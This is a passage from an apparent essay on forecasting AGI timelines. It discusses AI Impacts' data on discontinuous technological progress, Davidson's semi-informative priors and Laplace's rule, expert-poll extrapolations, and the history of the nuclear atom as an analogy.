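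Both cases have the same weakness as Rutherford's. People remember them because the forecasts look foolish now. People rarely quote an engineer who predicted fifty years for something that took fifty years or still hasn't happened. It would be just as easy to list forecasts that were too optimistic, such as Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which took forty. To find out how often slow progress gives way to a jump, someone would have to study cases that weren't chosen because their forecasts failed.

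### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) comes closer to doing this. Its researchers, who kept extending it until 2020, collected past values of measures such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing and looked for any that were far above the earlier trend. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it was. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead. The researchers counted a jump of at least a hundred years as large. They called a large jump robust if they also judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new value plainly broke from it.

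They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a hundred years or more | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the fourteen large and robust jumps, so sudden change is not limited to a few famous cases. On average, a trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years, which gives it roughly a 1 per cent chance of one in a decade. Yet these jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend.

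Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they started with around ninety suggestions, many of which came from personal contacts and from questions on Facebook and Quora. People asked for examples of sudden progress naturally think of dramatic inventions, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. Katja Grace, who led the project, says in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that many of the sources are unreliable, but she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

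In several of the ten events, somebody wanted an extreme result on one measure and was willing to pay for it. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, when the previous record was about 13. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It lost money for years. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Most of the ten events were not cases of a field waiting for an insight.

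Two of the events fit well with the idea that new insights cause jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, which relied on a newly discovered physical process, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The other event involved superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked near that limit, in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later another worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. Grace notes that both cases involved changes in basic science, but leaves open whether insights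 produce jumps more often than ordinary improvement does.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different sort of surprise. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the first Wright aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump was large because years of steady improvement in aeroplane speed affected the record all at once. The same thing happened with intercontinental missiles in 1957, and she thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted it. A field can therefore appear to make little progress on the measure people care about while it is improving quickly on another.

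### Were the years before a breakthrough empty?

The insight argument works only if the years just before a breakthrough look much like earlier years. In a later post on how major technologies arrive, AI Impacts found that those years usually look different. Artificial light, for example, got brighter only slowly from 1800 to the 1930s. Powerful electrical lamps and, during the Manhattan Project, explosive argon flashes then appeared before the first laser in 1960. Penicillin followed another drug that doctors had already called a "magic bullet". Even nuclear weapons followed a notable improvement in ordinary explosives, although that improvement probably wouldn't have warned anyone about fission.

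The same post also partly supports Yudkowsky. Experts often disagreed about basic matters until the technology worked. The engineers of the first Atlantic telegraph cable argued about how signals travel along very long wires, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Forecasters may therefore wait too long if they wait for experts to agree, though watching for faster progress might give them some warning. The post presents these patterns as tentative. Its sample leans towards dramatic advances, and its author sees about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

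First versions were also usually poor. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception, but its builders had a war to win, spent about $23 billion in 2018 money, and started after the necessary breakthroughs in physics had been made. A breakthrough in AI could likewise be sudden and still leave years of work before a machine could do nearly everything a person can.

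The discontinuity study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in recognising images. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Even AlexNet, the 2012 program that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two measures of narrow skills cannot settle how general intelligence will arrive, but these two do not suggest that AI stands still until somebody has a new idea.

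A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that AI might be more like big ships than like lasers, with progress coming mostly from larger versions of what already exists. In that case, progress could still speed up abruptly if somebody paid for a much larger version. But the limit would be money or hardware, which forecasters can at least try to count.

### Sudden does not mean soon

Suppose a field does need a single insight, and the chance that somebody has it is 1 per cent in every year, however long people have been looking. The chance of ten more years without it is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent, so the chance of a breakthrough in the next decade is about 10 per cent. This is true whether the field has gone ten years without a breakthrough or a hundred. The breakthrough will come without warning, but at any time before it, the average remaining wait is a hundred years.

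A comment under Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point with a twenty-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that produces it. That forecast is sound, even though it will look silly a moment later. Some of the famous bad predictions may have been like this. If so, they are no reason to think that experts are too pessimistic today, since even a perfect forecaster would sometimes make predictions that look just as bad afterward.

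The wait also depends heavily on how many insights are missing. The table gives the chance that researchers find all of them within ten years if they have to find them in order, at most one a year.

| Insights still missing | 1% chance of the next one each year | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| Two | 0.4% | 9% | 62% |
| Three | 0.01% | 1% | 32% |

Every probability in the table is for a field that advances by sudden insights, yet they range from almost no chance to near certainty. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years reflects the same uncertainty. We can't tell which row or column AI is in from knowing that insights come suddenly, or from the example of the chemists who waited for the nuclear atom.

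In his 1963 article, Claude Shannon put machines smarter than people a long way off, but he also warned, as Muehlhauser quotes him, "We cannot foresee the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution." He thought forecasters tended to predict faster trains and miss the aeroplane. If he was right, a long history of failing to reach a goal doesn't show that the goal is still far off. This removes one reason to expect a long timeline, but it isn't evidence for a short one.

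It may not remove the reason entirely, though. In these examples, the age of the field makes no difference because the yearly chance is fixed and known. But nobody knows the yearly chance for AI, and a long run of failures is some evidence that it is low.

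## How much seventy years of failure should lower the odds

Someone who does not know the yearly chance of success can still calculate how much a run of failures should lower their estimate of it. The amount depends mostly on what they would have guessed in 1956, before any failures.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the basic method to decide how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same chance of success. He didn't know what that chance was, so he began by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

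For AI, each year of research can count as a trial. If the chance of success in a year is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power of n. The average of this over every p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). So someone using Laplace's method in 1956 would have given 64 straight failures a chance of 1 in 65, and 65 a chance of 1 in 66. Once the 64 have happened, the chance that the next year also fails is 1/66 divided by 1/65, or 65/66, which leaves a 1 in 66 chance of success. In general, after n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

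In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. (The cost condition makes this a little harder to reach than human-level machine intelligence.) He counted 64 failed years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to the end of 2020. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years as well is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 per cent. So the rule gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

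Davidson rejects this figure because the rule's starting odds are far too high. Before any trials, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Even the Dartmouth proposers hoped for much less from their first summer. The 64 failures lower the odds a long way, but not far enough, because the rule leaves out what people already knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

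The rule also gives different answers for trials of different lengths. Counting each trial as two years instead of one lowers the chance of success in the first ten years from 91 to 83 per cent. Counting each trial as a month raises it to 99 per cent. Nothing about AI has changed, so the method must be flawed.

### Starting from a lower guess

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how to repair Laplace's rule. The rule gives the same answer as counting past successes and failures, starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Davidson calls these virtual successes and failures. He usually keeps the single virtual success but adds many more virtual failures, to represent what people already knew about how hard such projects are.

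With one virtual success and b virtual failures, the first-trial probability is 1/(1 + b). This is the chance of success that someone would have given to the first year of research. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(1 + b + n). Multiplying together the chances of failure for the next m years makes the terms cancel, as they did before, and the chance of success at some point in those m years comes to

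m / (b + n + m).

The table applies this to a period of 16 years, first as it would have looked in 1956 and then after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance of 64 failures in a row | Chance of success in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 43% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 61% | 8.9% |
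| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 94% | 1.5% |

Seventy years of failure is strong evidence against the early optimists' view, but it should barely change the estimate of someone who always expected a long search. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is about 1 in 300, which means he would have given even odds of success within about 300 years. Someone who started with that guess should lower their estimate of the chance of success in the next 16 years from 5.1 to 4.2 per cent. Someone who started with Laplace's rule should lower theirs from 94 to 20 per cent.

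Suppose that in 2021 somebody who bases their pessimism on the record put the chance of success by 2036 at only 1 per cent. To get that answer from the formula, they must start with about 1,520 virtual failures, which would have given 1.04 per cent in 1956. Sixty-four years of failure therefore lowered their estimate by only 0.04 of a percentage point. The rest of their pessimism comes from their prior belief that the problem would take more than a thousand years. Brooks may well be right that the goal is very hard, but six decades without success are not enough to show that it is as hard as he thinks.

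If 2026 also ends without success, there will have been 70 failures. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 then gives a chance of success between 2027 and 2036 of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. In 1956, the same calculation would have given 3.2 per cent for the first ten years.

### Choosing the guess

The answer now depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson drew on four reference classes to estimate it, and thought the arguments from all of them were fairly weak.

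| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
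| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Tom Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that were successfully developed, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out projects that failed, for his cautious estimate he assumes only a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years. That corresponds to a first-trial probability (the chance of success in the first year) of 1 in 300.

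He checked the method against the technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. If each of ten such projects had a high chance of success, the method would predict many world-changing inventions every decade. He expected fewer than one every twenty years from the whole group, so the chance for any one of them must be low.

Davidson based the ceiling of 1 in 130 on how rarely any technology has transformed society as much as AGI might. He assumed this had happened twice, and gave more weight to periods of faster technological progress. The best data, collected by AI Impacts, are on the mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

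He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 based on this evidence, and added that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. The evidence for the low end is especially thin, because two of the classes give only upper bounds and just one gives a lower bound. That lower bound, 1 in 3,000, would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.5%. A sceptic can therefore hold their position, but has to defend a view about how hard big research goals are in general.

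### When the search began, and what counts as a try

The formula also needs a start date for counting failures. Davidson mostly used 1956, but considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. If nobody could have succeeded before then, the earlier failures are weak evidence about the chances today. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 50, starting the count in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12 to 19 per cent. With 1 in 300, the later start makes little difference because the early failures barely lowered the estimate. If McCarthy was right that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, more of the early failures should count.

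Choosing a very early start date also lowers the estimate, but only from 4.2 per cent to about 3 if early years get less weight than modern ones. Someone might argue for such a date because people have been trying to save themselves work for as long as there have been societies. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut the estimate to 0.22 per cent, but people in the Bronze Age did little that could count as trying to build a thinking machine. When Davidson gave less weight to years with slower technological progress, smaller populations or slower economic growth, all the years before 1956 added up to about 140 to 220 modern ones.

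The choice of what to count as a trial matters more. Counting by calendar year gives 1960, when a handful of researchers worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson's main alternative counts a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1 per cent. He used percentages because the work needed might be ten times or a thousand times what people have done so far, and each additional researcher-year probably adds less than the one before.

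AI research was growing fast compared with other research. Davidson took 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014, as typical growth for a research effort. For AI he used about 11 per cent, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 trials, which lowers the odds, but the 16 years to 2036 also count for more, about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 per cent, twice the figure for calendar years.

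Davidson did the same with the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system, which was growing much faster still, and got about 15 per cent. Part of that increase comes from giving half the weight to versions that start counting late. If more effort or computing power improves the chances, the record is less discouraging than the number of years alone, because researchers made most of the effort recently and Davidson expected much more of it soon.

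His final estimate combines the three kinds of trial and starts with a 10 per cent weight on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted all these weights for the failures, so versions that had given success by 2020 a high probability ended up with less weight. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. His pessimistic assumptions gave 1 per cent by 2036, and his optimistic ones gave 18 per cent.

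Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. That person has never seen a program play chess or hold a conversation. The 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore a starting point from 2021, and anyone who knows what AI systems can do should adjust it. Davidson made one such adjustment himself, calculating that the chance falls to 4.6 per cent if the state of the technology in 2021 was enough to rule out AGI before the end of 2025.

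### Can the numbers bear the weight?

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written before Davidson published, the economist Robin Hanson says ideal mathematical papers state their assumptions at the start, while others make readers dig for them. In this case, readers must dig for the first-trial probability. A reader commenting on a copy of Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong is much harsher. The reader denies that AI research had any clear-cut first trial, or that such a trial could have a sensible probability, and calls the method useless.

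Restating the probability over a longer period answers part of the complaint about the first trial. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years, and people can argue about that figure directly without picturing a particular year in which researchers made their first attempt. Davidson chose his numbers over long periods like this, so dividing the same century into months instead of years changes almost nothing. The harder part of the complaint is that the 25 per cent may itself have no good basis. Epoch AI defends the approach but agrees that it depends very heavily on this input and on a subjective choice of reference classes.

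This method can also count the failures twice. Anyone who picks a first-trial probability today knows that seventy years of attempts have failed. If that knowledge made 1 in 300 seem more natural than 1 in 50, the formula lowers the estimate a second time for the same failures.

One academic who reviewed the work disliked using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and one we know nothing about both get 50 per cent, although a sensible person might bet on them differently. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 per cent gives some idea of his uncertainty, but he didn't say how confident he was that a reasonable answer must lie inside it.

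Another objection is that research builds on earlier work rather than consisting of separate tries, so the true chance of success in 1957 was close to zero however easy the problem might turn out to be. Davidson tested this with models in which AGI needs several independent achievements. To make the comparison fair, he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. The yearly chance then starts lower and overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent if two achievements are needed, and to 6.9 per cent if a hundred are.

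A more complicated task can look closer because the person in isolation does not know how many achievements remain, and by 2020 there might be only one. Somebody who claims to know that several remain gets a much lower probability. Suppose three do, each independent of the others and each with Laplace's generous 20 per cent chance by 2036. The chance of getting all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. By 2120 it is about 22 per cent. So a sceptic can get to a very low number, but only by looking at the state of the field and judging what is missing.

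A sceptic could also claim that researchers should have lowered their estimates more after each failure. How much a failure lowers the estimate depends on the number of virtual successes, which represents how sure someone was of their first guess. Someone who began with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and has seen a hundred failures should now think the chance is 1 in 110 if they started with ten virtual successes, 1 in 200 if they started with one, and 1 in 1,100 if they started with a tenth of one. With an infinite number, their estimate would stay at 1 in 100 however many failures they saw.

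A tenth of a virtual success represents a view that people could hold, that the problem is either quite easy or extraordinarily hard and a few decades of trying will show which. For someone who held this view in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the record is strong evidence, because 64 failures lower the chance of success over a 16-year period from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Davidson thinks nobody had good grounds for this view in 1956, and prefers between a half and one virtual success.

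Allowing that AGI might be impossible has a similar effect on optimists. Suppose two people each start out 20 per cent confident that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, the optimist gives it a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year, and the other person gives it 1 in 100. After 64 years of failure, the optimist is 67 per cent confident that AGI is impossible, while the other is only 29 per cent confident. The optimist now gives AGI a 5.9 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, slightly lower than the other's 6.3 per cent.

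Critics might worry that a method like this would give decent odds to anything people have long wanted, including the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. The alchemists' failures go back much further, few people still work on the problem, and there is more reason to think the stone is impossible to make. AGI is the central aim of a large and growing field, and humans already show that general intelligence is possible. This seems a fair answer, although the odds again depend heavily on which inputs are chosen.

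### Asking how far the field has come

Around 2012, Hanson began asking AI experts he met how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

One advantage of this method is that it uses evidence Davidson deliberately left out, from people who know the work. Experts may also be better at judging what happened in the past twenty years than at guessing dates, which Simon and others did so badly. But the results vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's informal survey and got 372 years, but got 36 years from a larger survey of researchers in 2016. Even for respondents to the 2016 survey with at least twenty years in their subfield, the figure was 142 years.

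It is also unclear what "5 per cent of the way" means. A dollar that doubles every year becomes \$65,536 after 16 years, about 6.5 per cent of the way to a million. At the average rate so far, the rest would take nearly 230 more years, but with continued doubling it takes only four. If AI progress compounds at all like this, experts could be right about the past twenty years and a forecast based on their answers would still be far too long.

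In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, uses Hanson's poll as an example of a more general mistake. He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but thinks it fails for tasks they cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend and people assume that future systems will just be better versions of present ones. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which by 2025 were among the abilities that people cared about most.

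Hanson's figure looks even stranger next to the growth in computing power. By Davidson's figures, the price of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. If that pace continued for the 380 years that remain after the first 5 per cent, a given budget would buy 10^65 (a 1 followed by 65 zeros) times as much computation. The budget that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would then pay for more than 10^88 calculations. Erdil puts the physical limit on all the useful computation that evolution could have done in producing people at about 10^45.

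Such growth can't continue for four centuries. But the experts' 5 per cent came from twenty years in which computers improved very quickly, so extending it in a straight line assumes that computers keep improving that fast for hundreds of years and that the machine still takes that long to build. Hanson could reply that computing power isn't the obstacle, and that someone with unlimited computers still wouldn't know what to run on them. If so, the absurdly large number doesn't refute him, but he would need another reason to think that ideas will keep coming at the same slow pace.

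Erdil prefers to base his estimate on the brain. He estimates that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 calculations in total by early 2025, and that evolution's 10^45 should be more than enough to find a learning method as good as the brain's. He treats each tenfold increase from the developers' total to evolution's as equally likely to be the one that produces such a method, and expects the developers' total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the fifteen tenfold increases, which gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure is probably higher, since developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

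Erdil's figure is as much a first guess as Davidson's, but failure raises it instead of lowering it. Davidson's method has no upper limit on how hard the problem could be, so each failure makes the problem look harder and lowers the odds for the next attempt. Erdil's method has a limit, so if the next three steps fail, only twelve are left, and the chance of success in the three after that rises from 20 per cent to 25. Long failure would then be a reason to expect success sooner, provided that using more computation can find the method without anyone first understanding how intelligence works.

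## What the nuclear atom did for chemistry

Chemistry shows how far people can get in a field before they understand it. For more than a century, chemists made new substances and built large industries without knowing what atoms were made of. Then, between 1911 and 1927, physicists explained most of what the chemists had found. The new theory changed what chemists could explain much faster than it changed what they could make.

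### What chemists knew by 1910

In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier weighed substances before and after they reacted and found that the total weight stayed the same. In 1789 he published a list of 33 simple substances, meaning those that nobody had managed to break down, though he wrongly included light and heat. In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight, which explained why elements combine in fixed proportions.

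Atkins (2024) notes in *The evolution of the atom* that Dalton got many but not all of the relative weights right, and that some people suspect he never thought his atoms were real. For a century, chemists could treat atoms as a bookkeeping device. Most doubters accepted that atoms were real only around 1908, when Jean Perrin found that very different experiments gave consistent estimates of the number of atoms in a sample.

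Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869. When he listed the elements by atomic weight, similar ones recurred at intervals. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water. He trusted the pattern enough to leave gaps and describe the elements that would fill them. He predicted that one of these would have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886, and both predictions were very close.

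Nobody could say why the periodic table repeated, or why it worked only with a few elements out of order by atomic weight. Tellurium is heavier than iodine, but iodine plainly belongs with chlorine and bromine, so Mendeleev put tellurium first. Chemists could often work out which atoms in a molecule were joined, and they drew the bonds as lines, but they did not know what a bond physically was.

J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron in 1897, pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons moving inside it. According to a 1909 textbook quoted by Wróblewski (2012) in *The Centennial of the Atomic Nucleus*, five electrons could share a ring, but a sixth would move to the centre, and a third ring would form once there were fifteen. Thomson thought that arrangements like these explained many of the facts of chemistry. His model was wrong, though many physicists found it convincing.

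### Particles that bounced back

The evidence against it came from a student exercise. In a 1936 lecture, excerpted in Pomona College's *Rutherford's incredible event*, Ernest Rutherford recalled that his assistant Hans Geiger had wanted a small project for the young Ernest Marsden. Rutherford suggested looking for alpha particles that had been deflected through a large angle. Some radioactive elements give off these fast, positively charged particles, which thin metal usually deflected by only about a degree.

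Geiger and Marsden (1909, *On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles*) put a radioactive gas in a glass tube with a thin mica window, and set up a screen coated with zinc sulphide, which flashes when an alpha particle hits it. A lead plate blocked the direct path from the tube to the screen, so particles had to bounce off a piece of metal near the window to reach it. They counted the flashes through a microscope and saw 67 a minute with gold and 3.4 with aluminium.

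They also tried stacks of thin gold foil. The number of particles coming back rose as they added foils and then levelled off, so the particles were turning back inside the metal, not at its surface. In a separate test with platinum, about one particle in 8,000 came back. Rutherford later compared this to firing a fifteen-inch shell at tissue paper and having it bounce back.

Large deflections were surprising because the positive charge in Thomson's atom fills the whole atom and pushes only weakly on a passing particle. A large deflection would have to be the sum of many small ones. Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, argued that small deflections could not add up to the pattern of large ones that Geiger had measured, so a large deflection must come from a single atom. Two large deflections in a row would be far too rare, because if the chance of one in a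 thin foil is 1 in 1,000, the chance of two is 1 in a million.

He could then work out how concentrated the charge must be. A particle heading straight for the centre stops when the repulsion has used up all its energy of motion. If the particle has mass m, speed u and charge E, and the centre has N units of charge of size e, it stops at a distance b where

½mu² = NeE / b.

With N at 100, Rutherford's rough figure for gold, a fast alpha particle would stop 3.4 × 10⁻¹² centimetres from the centre. That is about a three-thousandth of the radius of an atom, so the charge had to sit in a tiny region at the centre. The theory also predicted that the number of particles hitting a given area of screen would be proportional to 1/sin⁴(φ/2), where φ is the angle of deflection. This means about 190 times as many particles at 30 degrees as at 150. Geiger's early counts roughly agreed, and in 1913 he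 and Marsden published a much more thorough confirmation.

In 1911 Rutherford did not know whether the central charge was positive or negative, and he put off the question of why a nuclear atom would be stable. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron should lose energy as radiation and fall into the nucleus.

Rutherford's model explained the scattering of particles but, as Wróblewski says, hardly anything else, and few physicists took much notice. Many of the leading ones met in Brussels that autumn but did not discuss it in any session. Rutherford himself gave it two pages in a 700-page book in 1913. In October 1913 the Brussels conference took the structure of matter as its subject, and Thomson opened it with a long defence of his own atom. The conference did not give its whole programme to the nuclear atom until 1921. If somebody found the missing idea in AI and it had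 a similar reception, a poll of experts a year later might show no change.

### Numbering the elements

In 1913 Niels Bohr ruled out the atom's collapse by assumption. He proposed that electrons can have only certain energies, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that they give off light only when they drop from one level to another. For a single electron around a nucleus with charge Z, the energy at level n is −13.6 × Z²/n² electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy). The formula matched the colours of light from hydrogen almost exactly, although Atkins points out that Bohr's picture of electrons circling the nucleus like planets was wrong.

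A drop from level 2 to level 1 releases 13.6 × (1 − 1/4) × Z², or 10.2 × Z², electronvolts. In a heavier atom the electron that drops gives off an X-ray. Another electron usually stays close to the nucleus and cancels about one unit of its charge, so the energy is roughly

10.2 × (Z − 1)² electronvolts.

Henry Moseley, a young physicist in Rutherford's laboratory, measured the wavelengths of these X-rays in the autumn of 1913. He could do so because Max von Laue had recently discovered that crystals diffract X-rays. Moseley's colleague C. G. Darwin, in *Moseley’s Determination of Atomic Numbers*, recalls that Rutherford at first discouraged the two of them from working on X-rays because nobody in Manchester knew much about the technique.

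Moseley mounted blocks of different elements on a small railway inside a vacuum tube and moved each in turn into a beam of electrons. The block gave off X-rays, and a crystal reflected each wavelength at a different angle onto a photographic plate. Most exposures took five minutes. The table shows the wavelengths that Moseley (1913) found for the strongest X-ray, now called K-alpha, from four neighbouring metals. The energies are calculated from those wavelengths, and the last column shows the value of Z that the formula gives for each metal.

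| Metal | Atomic weight | Wavelength (10⁻⁸ cm) | Energy (thousand electronvolts) | Z from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 55.8 | 1.946 | 6.37 | 25.99 |
| Cobalt | 58.9 | 1.798 | 6.90 | 27.00 |
| Nickel | 58.7 | 1.662 | 7.46 | 28.04 |
| Copper | 63.5 | 1.549 | 8.00 | 29.01 |

The values are almost exactly whole numbers. Cobalt is 27 and nickel is 28, although cobalt is heavier. Modern measurements put the two energies at 6.93 and 7.48, which round to the same numbers. Nave notes in *Moseley's Investigation of X-rays* that most physicists had regarded weight as the key to the order of the table. Chemists already had chemical reasons for putting cobalt first, and these values added a physical one. The weights were not fully explained until James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons add weight but no charge, and a cobalt atom has 32 of them, while the most common kind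 of nickel atom has only 30.

Moseley pointed out that anyone could find these whole numbers in the X-rays "without using any theory of atomic structure". Finding them had required only a new instrument. The theory of the nuclear atom explained that each number was the charge on an element's nucleus, as Antonius van den Broek had already suggested.

Chemists could also use atomic numbers to work out how many elements they had not yet found. Between aluminium (13) and gold (79), Moseley left gaps at 43, 61 and 75. He missed a fourth, at 72, because he had counted thulium twice. He thought the missing elements "should not be difficult to find", since he could predict their X-rays. For element 43, interpolating between its neighbours gives a wavelength of about 0.68 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres.

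He was half right. In 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy identified element 72, hafnium, by its X-rays. They had looked in zirconium ores because Bohr's theory implied that the element would resemble zirconium. Another group reported element 75 in 1925. Chemists also knew that elements 43 and 61 were missing, but both are radioactive and almost absent from nature, so nobody had a confirmed sample of either until physicists made them, in 1937 and 1945.

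### What took longer

Gilbert Lewis, a chemist at Berkeley, proposed in 1916 that a chemical bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share. Chlorine has seven electrons in its outer layer and hydrogen has one. If each contributes an electron to a shared pair, chlorine has eight outer electrons and hydrogen has two, which makes both atoms stable. Chemists could now interpret each line between atoms in their diagrams as a shared pair of electrons.

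It is unclear how much this depended on the discovery of the nucleus. Lewis was sketching atoms as cubes with electrons at the corners in 1902, nine years before Rutherford's paper. He mainly needed Thomson's electron and Mendeleev's table. He also disliked Bohr's orbiting electrons, which seemed hard to reconcile with bonds that point in fixed directions.

The periodic table's repeating pattern went unexplained until 1925, when Wolfgang Pauli proposed that no two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state. Quantum theory gives n² states at level n, not counting the electron's spin. Since spin can take two values, a level has room for 2n² electrons, which is 2, 8, 18 and 32 for the first four levels. Pauli's rule stops all the electrons in an atom from crowding into the lowest level, so they fill one state after another, and elements with similar outer electrons behave alike.

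The rows of the periodic table contain 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 elements, so every number except 2 appears twice. Atkins explains that once an atom has several electrons, the states at one level no longer all have the same energy. Some states at a lower level therefore fill after the next level has started to fill, which makes the row lengths repeat.

In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms stick together. Their simple approximation gave about two-thirds of the measured bond strength, which was enough to show that shared electrons could hold a molecule together. Their paper is the usual starting point for quantum chemistry.

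Whether the change looks sudden or gradual depends on the starting date. Moseley's first measurements came only two years after Rutherford's paper. Heitler and London's calculation came 32 years after the discovery of X-rays in 1895, with radioactivity, the electron, quantum theory and X-ray diffraction in between. A forecaster in 1890 would have had little warning, but one in 1905 could have seen that physicists were finding parts inside the atom and proposing models of how they fit together, and that something was likely to come of it. Jean Perrin and Hantaro Nagaoka had already suggested atoms with a heavy centre, in 1901 and 1904. This history is much closer to AI Impacts' finding that the years before a breakthrough tend to look unusual than to the idea that they look like any others.

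### Dyes and fertiliser came first

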